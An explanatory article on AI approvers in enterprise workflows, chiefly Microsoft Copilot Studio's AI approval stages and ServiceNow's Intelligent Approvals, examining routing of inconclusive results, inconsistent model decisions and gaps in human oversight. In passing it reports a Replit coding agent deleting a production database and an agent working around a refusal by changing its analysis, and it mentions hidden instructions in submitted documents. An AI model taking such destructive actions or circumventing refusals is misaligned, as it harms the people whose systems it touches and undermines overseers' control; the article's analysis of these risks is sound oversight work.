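# AI models as approvers in enterprise approval workflows

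## What is an AI approver, and how does it differ from a rule, a recommendation and a human sign-off?

An approval workflow is a fixed sequence of stages that a request must pass before the action goes ahead. Companies use these workflows for expenses, purchases, access requests and changes to their computer systems. Traditionally, a person or a simple automatic rule has decided each stage. An AI approver is a language model that approves or rejects the request without a person confirming the decision at that stage. Microsoft offers "AI approvals" as a preview feature of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents and automations. The trade outlet Cloud Wars covered the feature's launch in September 2025.

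Suppose an employee, the requester, claims back $1,200 she spent on a work trip. She uploads her receipts and a two-sentence explanation of why she travelled. The company's approval policy, the written instructions for judging such claims, asks for a receipt for every item and a business reason. In the example workflow in Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, a model reads the claim first. If the model rejects it, the process ends. If the model approves it, a plain condition checks the amount. Claims over $5,000 go to a manager, and smaller ones, including hers, are approved without any colleague looking at them.

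Each of those decision points is a stage. Escalation means passing a request to a person, either because the model did not settle it or because a rule, such as the $5,000 limit, requires a person. A model can also return an inconclusive result, neither yes nor no. A wrong approval would be letting the claim through when one of the receipts was for a private dinner. A wrong rejection would be refusing the claim because the model misread a blurred but valid receipt. These systems are hard to check in large part because nobody complains about a wrong approval, whereas an employee will usually complain about a wrong rejection.

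A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a policy, a claim and an instruction to decide, it produces a decision and some reasons. Many models also accept images as input. On its own, a model only produces text, so the surrounding workflow software makes the payment when the model writes "Approve". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as software systems that contain one or more models and take actions in some environment, such as clicking a button on a person's behalf. An AI approver doesn't need the freedom to take such actions, because it only receives one request and returns one decision.

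### Four ways to settle a request

The oldest form of automatic approval is a fixed rule. Atlassian's *Create and update automation rules*, a guide for teams that manage changes to IT systems, describes one rule that sets a change's risk according to the importance of the affected system, and another that automatically approves routine "standard" changes. ServiceNow, whose software handles requests and changes for IT departments, has a similar feature. In the forum post *How to set up auto approvals using Change Approval Policies?*, Kiran_25 asked how support groups could set the conditions under which their own approvals happen automatically. With a fixed rule, nobody examines the individual request, so a bad one is stopped only if someone wrote a condition in advance that catches it. A rule that approves a bad request once will approve the same request again. Responsibility is fairly easy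 to trace, since the rule has an owner and anyone can read it.

A model can also recommend while a person decides. In ServiceNow's *Generate approval recommendations with generative AI*, the approver opens a request, asks the software for a recommendation, reads it, and selects Approve or Reject. The model is not an AI approver here because the person makes the decision and can stop a bad request. The weakness of this arrangement is that disengaged users approve with less care, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. The approval record does not show how carefully the person considered the request.

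In pre-screening, the model reviews each request first, and a person sees only the ones it doesn't settle. The consultancy Inogic built an example for invoices, described in *Multi-Stage AI Invoice Approval in Dynamics 365 Using Copilot Agents* (2026). If the model approves an invoice, the process ends. If it rejects one, a manager gets an email with the extracted totals and two buttons, and can overturn or confirm the rejection. The manager can't catch a wrong approval, because approved invoices are never sent to them. If approvals went to the manager and rejections ended the process, the manager would miss wrong rejections instead. The record of decisions is also split, because the model decides some invoices and the manager decides the others.

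Studies of literature screening show how much depends on that first cut. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how people and models sorted 1,131 research papers by title and abstract into those worth reading in full and those to drop. Two runs of GPT-5.4 under nominally identical conditions had similar totals, and each run, like the human screeners, found between 82 and 83 percent of the papers known to be relevant. Yet the two runs disagreed on 94 papers, including 29 relevant ones that only one run had kept. Sorting papers is different from approving invoices, but in both cases the items a person sees can depend on which run processed them.

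Finally, a model can decide alone. Inogic's *Automating Training Request Approvals Using AI in Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) builds a workflow for training requests with a single AI stage and no manual stages, so nobody in the workflow can stop a bad request. The model evaluates the request, and the flow updates its status. Cloud Wars quoted Microsoft's product manager for the feature as saying that "Humans always stay in control, as they can veto approval decisions". That is true if a human stage follows the model's decision. Otherwise, a person would have to find the decision in the log after it had already taken effect. The log records the model's decision and stated reasons, but nobody considered the request and put their name to the decision. The people who chose the model and wrote its instructions probably never saw the request.

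A single workflow can combine these arrangements. In the opening example, a fixed rule separates small claims from large ones, and a model decides the small ones alone and pre-screens the large ones. Asking who could have stopped a particular request is therefore more useful than asking whether a workflow "has a human in the loop".

### What a model adds to a rule, and what it gives up

A rule can compare a number in a field with a limit, but it cannot tell whether a receipt for one main course fits a claim for "client dinner, six people". The advantage of an AI model, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals*, is that it can interpret PDFs and images attached to a request, read a written justification, check it against the policy and then decide. People previously had to review contracts, invoices in many different layouts and free-text explanations, because no one could write the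 conditions for a rule to do it.

The same gap exists for software actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a command to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether the command is safe depends on how the project uses those files, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. But they also point out that a rule allowing reads in only one folder gives the same answer every time, that a machine can check it instantly, and that anyone can verify afterwards that it was followed.

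In its announcement of the feature, Microsoft wrote that the AI "follows your rules exactly". That is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft warns of in its FAQ: wrong decisions, misread scans and "inconsistent outcomes on similar requests". The FAQ is more credible because of how language models produce answers.

A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one according to a setting called temperature. At zero, the software takes the most probable option. Above zero, it draws at random, with more probable options coming up more often. In the simplest case, where the decision is a single random draw and "Approve" has probability p, the chance that two runs on the same claim give different decisions is 2p(1 − p). That is about 4 percent when p = 0.98 and just under 50 percent when p = 0.55.

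Microsoft's FAQ therefore advises a temperature near zero. This removes most of the randomness, but perhaps not all of it, because the model's probabilities shift slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several processors and models and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, they should affect the answer only when two options are almost equally probable. A low temperature makes answers more consistent without making them more accurate, so a model that misreads the policy will misread it the same way each time.

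An AI approver can decide the same request differently on different tries. For *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers wrote 310 deliberately borderline requests under nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the games shop Steam. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, decided each request four times. It gave the same answer every time on 245 requests, but approved in some tries and denied in others on the remaining 65.

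The model's errors are harder to excuse on requests with a computable answer. The researchers wrote 24 requests that each turn on one step of arithmetic or counting, such as whether a return came within 14 days across the end of a month. The model got 79.9 percent right, while ordinary code gets all of them right. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers ran the model at temperature 1.0 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A stronger model with reasoning on would very likely do better. But on a separate set of borderline requests, switching reasoning on cut the approval rate from 54.4 to 25.0 percent, with no change to the policy or the requests. An administrator who changes that setting may unintentionally change how strict the company's approvals are.

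A rule also uses only the fields it names, whereas a model's decision can depend on anything in its input. Yao and colleagues gave a model a Steam refund request together with three similar past cases. The model approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve".

### The ServiceNow thread

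People sometimes try to use a model where a rule would do. In *Auto Approve Change Requests using Now Assist Skills and AI Agents*, a February 2026 thread on ServiceNow's community forum, a user wanted Now Assist, ServiceNow's generative AI, to approve changes automatically. Now Assist would approve a change if the risk was low or moderate and the impact was low. Otherwise, it would reject the change and suggest a manual review by the change advisory board (CAB), a group of people who vet changes.

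Another member asked why this should not be an ordinary automation built in Flow Designer, ServiceNow's automation tool. The user replied that this was a use case for AI, without saying why. The member answered that AI would be "unnecessary overhead". In a companion thread, *Now Assist Skill Kit task*, the same member suggested classing such changes as standard changes, which need no approval.

The sceptic is right about the problem as the user stated it. The decision depends on two fields with a handful of possible values each, so a flow can cover every combination and get it right every time. A model adds cost and some chance of error, and there is no document for it to read.

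The case for using a model is stronger one step earlier, when the risk field is filled in. A model that reads the description of a change might detect that a "minor configuration update" touches the payment server. A fixed rule can then approve the change based on the risk field. This division of labour seems sensible, but the approval then depends on the model's assessment of the risk, even though the log will show a fixed rule at the final step.

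### When the requester is an agent

In all of these examples a person requests approval, but an AI agent can request it too. Its operators may require approval before certain steps, such as making a payment or running a command that deletes files. A second model that gives this approval while the agent works is a reviewer model. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of cooperating agents in simulated company workflows, includes an "approval agent" of this general type. Its instructions restrict it to the policy files and the submission, and let it approve, reject, demand prior approval or ask for missing documents. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "approver" of an agent's actions may be a human or another AI.

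Approving an employee's request and approving an AI agent's action share a name and a mechanism, but evidence about one transfers poorly to the other. An approver can check an expense claim against a written policy and question the employee who filed it. With an agent's action, the approver has to judge whether it fits what the user wanted, and the user may have written only "fix this bug". Agents can also generate far more requests. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can set off dozens of approval prompts, enough to wear down a person's attention. Avoiding that fatigue is the main attraction of handing the job to a model. An agent may also respond to a refusal by finding another route. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user doesn't supply the key to an analysis tool, so the agent changes the analysis to no longer need the tool.

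Timing matters in both cases, and more with agents because they act quickly. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how a gate can work. The system sends the request to the approver and suspends that line of the agent's work, while the agent can do other things. If the approver rejects the request, the agent receives a refusal with reasons. If the approver accepts it, the system restores a saved snapshot and continues from where it stopped, with the same parameters. Keeping the parameters the same prevents the system from making a different payment from the one approved, for example.

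Review after the fact can find errors and show how common they are. It also lets a company recover an overpaid expense from the next salary or revoke an access right, though by then the holder may have copied the files. It cannot unsend an email. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. A later review can establish how that happened, but recovering the data depends on the backups. Only a check before the action could have prevented the deletion. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 had some form of approval before an action.

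A check before an action has to cover every request that matters, whereas a later review can take a sample. Someone therefore has to decide which actions matter, and Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent told to ask before "consequential" actions will reliably recognise them. Microsoft's roadmap (2026) lists a feature, still marked as in development on 1 September, that takes this judgement away from the agent. The builder can require approval for individual tools, such as those that send emails or process payments. Under this fixed rule, the agent pauses whenever it tries to use one of those tools, whatever its instructions say, and a person decides whether to approve.

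## How do AI approval stages in Microsoft Copilot Studio decide and route a request?

Copilot Studio's AI approval stages let a model make decisions that a person used to make, whereas the per-tool control on Microsoft's roadmap would have a person check an agent's actions before they happen. Microsoft's *Build advanced approvals in agent flows* (2025) announced a public preview on 8 May of approvals with several stages and conditions between them. At that point, only people and fixed conditions made decisions. Microsoft planned to preview AI stages in July 2025 but announced them on 3 September. It now calls the whole feature multistage approvals.

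### Setting up an AI stage

Multistage approvals are available only in agent flows, the automations built in Copilot Studio. A flow starts with a trigger, such as an employee submitting a claim, and then performs a series of actions. When it reaches the action "Run a multistage approval", the software starts the approval, sends requests to anyone assigned a stage, and waits for the outcome before the next action, such as making a payment.

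The person who builds the flow, whom Microsoft calls a maker, opens this action and adds the stages. A manual stage needs a title, one or more approvers and the details they should see. An AI stage takes more work. In Microsoft's documentation, the maker goes through these steps:

1. Write the instructions, meaning the criteria for the decision, in ordinary language.
2. Insert inputs where the instructions refer to them. An input is a named placeholder for a text, document or image that differs from one request to the next. The maker can also add company knowledge, such as a policy.
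3. Choose a model.
4. Upload a sample for each input and select Test. After some seconds the screen shows a decision, with the rationale (the model's stated reasons) below it.
5. Set the next step for each decision.
6. Save, and connect each input to a value from earlier in the flow, such as the amount an employee typed into a form.

Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a 45-minute training exercise, takes makers through a complete example. An AI agent collects a claim from an employee and calls the flow. The AI stage receives the reimbursement policy and the claim's date, amount, category, reason and receipt. Its instructions list four grounds for rejection, any one of which is enough: a date outside the policy's effective period, a category the policy doesn't allow, a missing or unclear receipt, or an amount over one of the policy's limits. If the model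 approves the claim, a condition sends it to a manager if it is above €300 and otherwise ends the process with the claim approved.

The decision also depends on which inputs the maker chooses. The instructions set a monthly limit, but none of the six inputs shows what the employee has already claimed that month. According to Microsoft's FAQ, an AI approval can work only with data that the maker explicitly provides. Five claims of €290 could therefore each pass without reaching the manager, although together they exceed the monthly limit. None of the four grounds involves comparing the amount the employee typed with the amount on the receipt. The policy document might require that comparison, but a careful maker would write it into the instructions and add the month's running total as another input.

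### Where each decision leads

An AI stage returns one of three results. By default, an approved request continues to the next stage, and a rejected request ends there as rejected. If the model reaches neither decision, the software labels the result "Analysis failed", and the request also continues to the next stage.

Microsoft lists contradictory or off-topic instructions and insufficient information as common causes of "Analysis failed". Blurry images, password-protected files and corrupted documents also make it more likely. But Microsoft says only that the label "might" appear in these cases. The model could instead guess, and the log would then contain an ordinary approval or rejection with no sign of trouble.

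The maker can change the routes. In Inogic's invoice workflow, for instance, a rejection goes to a manager. The maker can also place conditions between stages. A condition compares an input with a value, and then continues, approves, rejects or jumps to another stage. The left side of the comparison must be an input, such as the amount of a claim, which the flow supplies before the approval starts. An earlier AI stage's decision is not an input, so a condition apparently can't test whether the model approved the claim.

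AI stages consume Copilot Credits, Microsoft's unit of billing, and an approval stalls if the company doesn't have enough of them.

### Four claims in Microsoft's example

After the AI screening and the $5,000 condition, the expense workflow from the previous section continues with a manager, a second AI stage that checks the budget, and a review by the finance department. The examples below show how the default routes handle four claims.

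| Claim | Result of the AI screening | What follows | Does a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Approved | The condition ends the process as approved | No |
| $7,000 | Approved | Manager, then AI budget check, then finance review | Yes: the manager, and finance if the claim gets that far |
| $7,000 | Rejected | The process ends as rejected | No |
| $400 | "Analysis failed" | Probably the condition, which ends the process as approved | Probably not |

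The $4,000 claim depends on a single run of a single model. If the model misreads the receipt, no later stage can correct it.

The approved $7,000 claim still needs approval from two people, the manager and then someone in finance, before the company pays. Between those approvals, a second AI stage checks the budget. If that stage rejects the claim, the process ends before finance sees it, even though the manager has just approved it. The model can therefore overrule the manager, and no later stage lets a person reverse its decision.

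No one reviews the rejected $7,000 claim, because the $5,000 condition comes after the AI screening. The manager sees only the large claims that the model has approved, though a company adopting this design might believe that a manager reviews every large claim. If the rejection was wrong, the employee has to notice it and either raise it with someone outside the workflow or resubmit the claim.

Microsoft doesn't describe what happens to an inconclusive request like the $400 claim. According to Microsoft, approved and inconclusive requests both continue "to the next stage" by default. In the worked example, an approved request goes from the AI screening to the condition. If an inconclusive request takes the same path, the condition compares 400 with 5,000 and ends the approval as approved. The company would then pay a claim that neither a model nor a person had approved.

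This is an untested reading of the documentation, and there is some evidence against it. Microsoft also writes that a claim can skip the manager if it is under $5,000 "and the AI stage approves it", so the designers evidently didn't intend inconclusive claims to skip the manager. "Next stage" could also mean the next approval stage rather than the condition, in which case an inconclusive claim would skip the condition and go to the manager. But the condition in the example tests only the amount, and nothing else in the described workflow distinguishes an approval from a failure to decide.

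If the reading is correct, an employee with an unreadable receipt might do better than one whose receipt clearly shows a forbidden purchase, and someone who noticed this could upload a damaged file on purpose. The instructions in the training exercise offer some protection because they tell the model to reject unclear receipts, but other instructions may not mention them.

A maker can settle the question by running the whole flow on a small claim that is bound to confuse the model. The Test button in the AI stage shows the decision but doesn't route the claim. According to Microsoft's *Edit and manage your agent flow or workflow in the designer*, testing the whole flow saves and publishes any changes, then runs against the live system, so it would be wise to remove the payment step first. The training exercise has the same layout as the expense example but uses a trial claim of €343, so participants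 who follow its test instructions see a claim go to the manager and don't see what happens to a small one.

An inconclusive result is dangerous here because of the stage that follows the AI stage. In the budget check it is much less dangerous, because the finance review comes next. One fix would be for the surrounding flow to separate large claims from small ones before the approval starts, and to give large claims an approval that includes the manager. For small claims, the maker would set the AI stage to end the process when the model approves, and put a person in the next stage. That person would receive only the inconclusive claims. Microsoft's description of the routing settings suggests that this would work, but it also needs a test.

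Some workflows, such as Inogic's for training requests, have no next stage. Microsoft doesn't specify what happens in these workflows when an inconclusive result takes the default route.

### Who is in control

Microsoft writes in the same documentation that the next-step settings ensure "that humans are always in control", because people can make the final decision even after an AI stage. But only one of the four claims in the table is certain to reach a person.

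A Microsoft notice to administrators, reposted on the website itelio, more accurately states that makers "decide if approvals are automatic or if humans can veto them". Makers do have this control, but they exercise it in advance and over all claims at once. A maker who sets the threshold at $5,000 has decided that nobody needs to look at a $4,000 claim, and will probably never hear about one that should have been refused.

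An approval can also be canceled while it is running, according to *Human in the loop*, Microsoft's reference page for this group of actions. This could help when a claim waits two days for a manager, but it is of little use when only a model decides, since Microsoft advertises decisions within seconds.

Microsoft advises makers to ensure that requests for sensitive approvals, including financial transactions, reach a human stage. But the example in the same article lets a model make the final decision on expenses of up to $5,000. A routine expense claim is arguably not a sensitive transaction, but a company would have to decide that for itself.

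Even claims that reach a person may arrive with details missing. In Microsoft's training exercise, the manager's request contains the employee's name, the total and the stated reason, but not the receipt, category, date or policy, all of which the model had. The manager can judge whether "team bonding" is a good reason to spend €343, but can't tell from the request whether the receipt supports the amount. The maker can add more text to the request, but including files is harder because multistage approvals don't support attachments. The exercise has to convert the receipt into another format to get it to the model.

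### Where the reasons go

The software keeps the AI stages' decisions and rationales in two places. One is the approvals centre in Power Automate, Microsoft's general automation tool, where an approver in a completed approval can read them in its history. The other is the activity log of the prompt builder, the part of the product that runs instructions through a model. For each run, this log also contains the text, document or image that the model received. The FAQ recommends using the log to monitor the approval rate and look for errors.

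Microsoft describes the first view as one for approvers, but the $4,000 claim had no human approver. The other view is the activity log, which Microsoft presents as the place to see the runs of "your AI prompts", so its likely reader is the maker. When no person sees an approval, the reasons for it may therefore be available mainly to the maker, who wrote the instructions. The maker can tell whether the model followed them but may be less inclined to ask whether they were good.

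Neither description mentions the employee. Makers can send employees the reasons by other means, but Microsoft's exercise doesn't. Its instructions require the model to state every reason it rejected a claim, and one of the "golden rules" listed at the end is to return the outcome with its rationale. The flow then passes only the outcome, the employee's name and address, and the amount to the agent that writes the notification email. An employee whose claim the model rejected doesn't learn whether the problem was the category or a blurred receipt, which makes a wrong rejection harder to contest.

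### Writing the instructions

Much of the quality of an AI stage depends on a few paragraphs of instructions, and Microsoft gives 13 pieces of advice on writing them. One is to list either reasons to approve or reasons to reject, but not both. In Microsoft's example, the instructions are to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300. An expense of $400 meets both criteria, and the model returned "Analysis failed". In the four-stage workflow, these instructions would lead to the outcome in the last row of the table, where a claim that the model was told to reject may end up approved.

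In a second version of the example, the $300 limit applies only to meals. Most people would read this as a general rule with an exception, and would reject a $400 meal. Microsoft warns that the model won't be able to decide. Whether or not that is true of every model, the maker can easily avoid the problem by writing the exception out in full.

The advice to use only one kind of criterion has a drawback that Microsoft doesn't discuss. Microsoft's example of a good instruction is to reject a claim if the amount exceeds $500 or the receipt is missing. By implication, the model should approve everything else, including a $450 claim for a family holiday with a receipt. If the instruction instead lists conditions for approval, a claim that nobody anticipated should fail because it doesn't meet them. When wrong approvals are the greater worry, as they usually are if nobody checks the approved claims,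 the maker should list the conditions for approval and require all of them. This will produce more wrong rejections, but employees can complain about those.

Most of the other advice is about removing room for interpretation:

- Use measurable terms. "Within five business days of request date" is better than "reasonable".
- Name the document and the place in it where the model should look.
- State what happens exactly at a limit, and use the same word for the same thing throughout.
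- Compare two dates in the request, such as the expense date and the submission date. The model may not know today's date, so "this month" is risky.
- Provide for missing information, for example by telling the model to reject a claim without a category.
- Test with real documents, including incomplete ones and cases close to the limits.

This advice is sensible, and the rule about missing information is particularly useful because it turns some inconclusive results into rejections. However, the advice is in tension with the case for using a model. Microsoft's announcement promotes AI approvals for their ability to "apply nuanced logic", while the documentation tells makers to avoid criteria that require it. The FAQ adds that the model may miss an expense that a person would find too high for the trip.

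One set of example instructions for the model in the documentation lists five grounds for rejection: a total above $500, no receipt image, an expense that is too old, a blank manager signature, and an employee number in the wrong format. The maker needs a model only to extract the values from a scanned form, and perhaps to check for a signature. The flow can then check the amount, age and number format. Even good instructions don't protect against everything, because a submitted document can contain hidden instructions.

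### Which model to choose

Microsoft gives two different answers about which model to use for approval decisions. In the main documentation, it advises makers to favour more powerful models wherever possible, and prefers o3 to GPT-4.1. In the FAQ, it calls GPT-4.1 "typically ideal for most approval scenarios" and describes o3 as possibly better at complex logic but slower. Both models are from OpenAI, but o3 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

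For expense claims, the slower model seems the better default, since an employee who used to wait days for a manager won't mind waiting another minute. An agent that calls a flow may time out if it gets no reply within two minutes, but the training exercise gets around this by sending an empty reply at once and letting the approval continue. GPT-4.1 makes more sense for simple, high-volume tasks. A maker who switches models should rerun the old test cases, because the switch can change how strict the approvals are, as turning on reasoning did in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

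Both recommendations are also becoming outdated. As of January 2026, the FAQ listed GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, plus any models a company brings from Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's model-hosting service. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* reports that GPT-4o was retired for most agents in autumn 2025. Since then, GPT-5 has become generally available for agents, and the prompt builder gained two of Anthropic's Claude models in February 2026. AI stages record their runs in the prompt builder's log, so they may offer some of these newer models too, but Microsoft's approval documentation doesn't mention them.

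### Status and limits

Microsoft planned to make multistage approvals generally available on 15 October 2025 and AI approvals on 28 October, according to notices that itelio reposted. It then postponed AI approvals and said it would give a new date later. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft's documentation still marked all of these capabilities as preview features, which "aren't meant for production use". Microsoft's list of notable changes, which runs to May 2026, has no entry for their general availability. A simpler action that only asks a person for information left preview on 30 January 2026, according to Microsoft's release plan.

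The feature's future is also uncertain because Microsoft is introducing workflows, a second kind of automation in Copilot Studio, with a new designer. itelio reposted a notice that set its general availability for 3 August 2026. Microsoft documents multistage approvals only for the older agent flows and doesn't mention these approvals in its guide to both designers.

Currently, the same person can't be the approver in two stages of one approval, and a flow set up that way fails. This could be a nuisance for a small firm where one manager covers both the department and the budget. A flow can also start at most 50 approvals a minute, which is plenty for expense claims but might not be enough for requests from AI agents.

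The most awkward limit is that multistage approvals don't transfer between environments. Microsoft advises companies to test an approval thoroughly in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes do no harm, before using it. Normally a company would then export the tested flow and import it into the live environment, but someone has to rebuild a multistage approval there. Sharing a flow with a colleague causes the same problem. The rebuilt approval's instructions, routes and thresholds may therefore differ from the ones the company tested. If the person rebuilding it leaves out a ground for rejection, or sets a condition at $50,000 instead of $5,000, the flow will still run, and the company may not notice the mistake until it has made a payment that nobody reviewed. The company should repeat its tests after every rebuild.

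## How do ServiceNow's Intelligent Approvals and similar products decide?

In Copilot Studio, a maker writes the instructions and sets the routes by hand. With ServiceNow's Intelligent Approvals, a policy owner uploads the company's existing approval policy, and a model works out which requests the policy covers and how to judge them. ServiceNow (2026) announced general availability for May 2026. According to ServiceNow's *Explore intelligent approvals*, the product closes a gap between a company's policy and what its software enforces, because no developer has to translate the policy into code.

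### From a document to a decision

Suppose a company has a short policy on laptops. Employees can replace theirs after three years if the new one costs at most $1,800, and sooner if the old one is "damaged beyond reasonable repair". The policy owner turns this document into an AI approver as follows:

1. The owner uploads the document.
2. The model extracts the criteria for a decision and the trigger conditions, which determine the requests that the policy applies to.
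3. The software runs test scenarios and calculates a confidence score.
4. The owner reviews the model's interpretation, previews how it will apply, and looks for existing workflows that cover the same requests. The software also suggests improvements to the document, and the owner can upload a revised version.
5. The owner publishes the approval. From then on it applies to every incoming request that meets the trigger conditions.

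The trigger conditions need the closest review in step 4. If the model makes them too narrow, some laptop requests will go through the existing workflow. If it makes them too broad, the AI approver may decide server requests under a policy written for laptops.

When an employee submits a request, ServiceNow's Approver Agent evaluates it. *Configure intelligent approvals* lists the possible outcomes as auto-approve, auto-reject and can't decide. An employee who asks for a $1,500 replacement for a four-year-old laptop should get an automatic approval, while one whose laptop is a year old and works well should get an automatic rejection. If the laptop is two years old and has a broken hinge, the result should be "can't decide", because the policy doesn't define reasonable repair. ServiceNow's app store listing describes these decisions as based on "record data", so even the request to replace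 the four-year-old laptop could be inconclusive if it doesn't include the laptop's purchase date.

### What happens to the records

ServiceNow stores each person's pending decision on a request as an approval record. When the model approves or rejects a request, the software creates a new approval record with that result and adds a comment explaining the decision. It also marks any related approval records that are waiting for a person as "No Longer Required".

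When the model can't decide, the request falls back to the existing approval workflow, which sends it to a person. That person can see from notes on the request and the approval record that the AI attempted an evaluation without reaching a decision. This is a safer default than Copilot Studio's, where an inconclusive request continues to the next stage and may end up approved. But its safety depends on the existing workflow. If that workflow has a fixed rule that approves cheap hardware, an undecided request for a cheap laptop might be approved under that rule.

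ServiceNow warns that an existing workflow with the same trigger conditions will keep creating approval records for people. A laptop request could therefore appear in a manager's queue while the model is evaluating it. The model will usually finish first, and its decision then marks the manager's approval "No Longer Required". The company presumably wants this for a routine laptop.

But suppose the laptop is for someone who works with customer data, and the existing workflow also requires the security team's approval. ServiceNow writes that the software updates "any related approval records" but doesn't explain which records count as related. If the security team's record is one of them, a policy that covers only age and price would cancel the security check. The policy owner can use an option called "Potential overlapping approvals" to find workflows that run on the same records. A company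 should also submit a test request that needs two different approvals and check whether both are still required.

ServiceNow's explanatory comment is easier to find than the reasons in Copilot Studio because it is attached to the approval itself. Approvers can also review the history of automatic approvals. The product's homepage shows how many requests each policy has approved, rejected and left undecided, so anyone who checks it could notice a sudden jump in approvals after a policy is edited.

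### What the confidence score measures

The confidence score comes from trying out the policy on test data after it is uploaded and before it is published. ServiceNow calls this "test-time confidence scoring" in its store listing, which is confusing because researchers often use "test time" to mean the moment when a finished model answers a real request.

An earlier ServiceNow listing gives a better idea of what the score may mean. It describes tests that determine "how many approval decisions can be automated", and suggested edits that improve the policy's "automation score". Such a score would count decisions whether or not they were correct. If the model decided 90 of 100 test requests and got nine wrong, the score would be 90 percent, even though one in ten of its decisions was an error. A clearer policy might let the model decide the other ten requests too, which would raise the score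 to 100 percent even if it got all ten wrong.

The current listing refers to how confidently the AI makes each decision, so the score may now measure something else. ServiceNow doesn't say how it calculates the score, who writes the test scenarios, or whether each scenario comes with a correct answer. A policy owner would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred old requests that careful people have already decided and checking how often it agrees with them, counting approvals and rejections separately.

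ServiceNow also doesn't document whether a confidence threshold applies once the approval is live. It writes that a request goes to a person when the AI "can't make a confident decision", but gives no number and describes no setting. The software might calculate a confidence value for each request and compare it with a fixed limit, or the model might return "can't decide" as one of three possible answers.

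With an adjustable confidence threshold, an administrator could set a higher bar for a $50,000 purchase than for a $50 keyboard, and could raise it after a wrong approval. Without one, the main way to send more requests to people is to rewrite the policy. The company could add a sentence such as "a manager must decide any request above $5,000", but would then have to test whether the model reliably returns "can't decide" for those requests.

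The "can't decide" option also doesn't guarantee that people see the borderline requests. Tests by Yao and colleagues showed that a model can approve a borderline request on one run and deny it on the next. The model would probably choose "can't decide" for some of these requests. But when it approves one, the log looks the same as for a clear approval, and only running the same request again would show that it was borderline.

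### Who can change the policy

ServiceNow describes the policy document as the "single source of truth" for decisions. According to *Intelligent approvals*, a company can change a policy by updating the document, without having a developer rewrite the workflow. A new price limit can therefore take effect quickly, and the software is less likely to keep enforcing the old one.

However, the developer was also a check, because someone other than the policy's author had to read each rule, turn it into an exact condition and ask what the vague parts meant. With Intelligent Approvals, a policy owner who shortens "damaged beyond reasonable repair" to "damaged" because it reads better makes every employee with a scratched lid eligible for a new laptop. The edit affects every later request until somebody notices. A manager reading the shorter wording would probably have known what the company meant.

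According to ServiceNow's *Update source document*, the owner replaces a document by selecting the approval, clicking through a warning and uploading the new file, from which the system regenerates the approval. ServiceNow suggests reviewing the new interpretation and the proposed improvements afterwards. It promises "immediate enforcement" of updated policies but doesn't say whether the owner must publish a regenerated approval again before it takes effect. Until a company has tested this, it should assume that an upload may take effect at once.

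Regeneration also makes the model interpret the document again, so an owner who changes only the price limit might get slightly different trigger conditions too. The review should therefore cover the whole interpretation. The newest version in the store makes changes even easier by letting owners edit policies through a conversational interface.

Four roles control access to all this. ServiceNow's *Intelligent approvals reference* defines them roughly as follows:

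- A policy reader can view the approvals and the details of each run.
- A policy manager can also work on approvals, including uploading a new document.
- A policy admin can read, change and delete everything in the product.
- The runtime role gives access to the functions that evaluate requests.

In ServiceNow's description, the policy owner both writes and publishes the policy, and nobody else has to approve it. Many companies require a second person to approve even a small change to a server, so it would be odd to require less for a document used to decide thousands of requests. Companies can put the policy document through their own change process, but that would work only if the policy manager followed it.

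The default permissions are also broad. ServiceNow keeps each type of record, such as change requests, in its own table. ServiceNow's *Create an allowlist configuration* explains that policy managers can create intelligent approvals on any table an admin hasn't restricted. Someone given that role to manage laptop rules could therefore publish an approval that decides changes to the payment system. An admin can prevent this by requiring the admin role for the change request table. It would be wise to restrict every sensitive table this way before giving anyone the manager role.

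ServiceNow warns that AI decisions "may not account for all circumstances" and advises companies to maintain suitable human oversight, but lets them decide what that should be.

### Two ServiceNow tools that leave the decision to a person

ServiceNow also sells tools that help approvers without replacing them. The simpler one, the *Approval assistance AI agent*, is a chat assistant. A manager asks for her pending approvals in a chat window, for example in Microsoft Teams. The assistant lists them, gives details and answers questions. If an administrator has set this up, it also draws up a checklist from the company's policies and help articles. The manager then selects or types "Approve" or "Reject".

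The model can't approve anything here, though it influences what the human approver knows when she decides. Her name goes on the decision, and she can stop a bad request. But the tool's selling point is that she doesn't have to open the request page, so if the assistant's answer leaves out a detail from the full record, she may approve something she would have refused.

Recommendations for security exceptions influence the approver more directly. A security scanner might find a flaw in a server, and the team that runs the server might ask to postpone the repair until the supplier releases a patch. The approver has to decide whether the company can accept the risk until then. According to ServiceNow's *Approval recommendations using generative AI*, the model gives a recommendation to approve or reject, a confidence score and its reasoning.

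The model's inputs for this decision include the severity of the flaw, whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether the server faces the internet, how important the server is to the business, and how long the postponement would last. A busy approver would need some time to collect all of that, so the tool may well improve decisions.

Two of the other inputs are more doubtful. One is the number of times the company has approved and rejected similar requests. If approvers have accepted 45 of 50 postponements, that may mean that most were harmless or that nobody looked closely. When an approver follows the model's advice and accepts another, the count rises to 46, and the model uses that count in its next recommendation. The refund tests by Yao and colleagues showed how strongly past decisions can influence a model.

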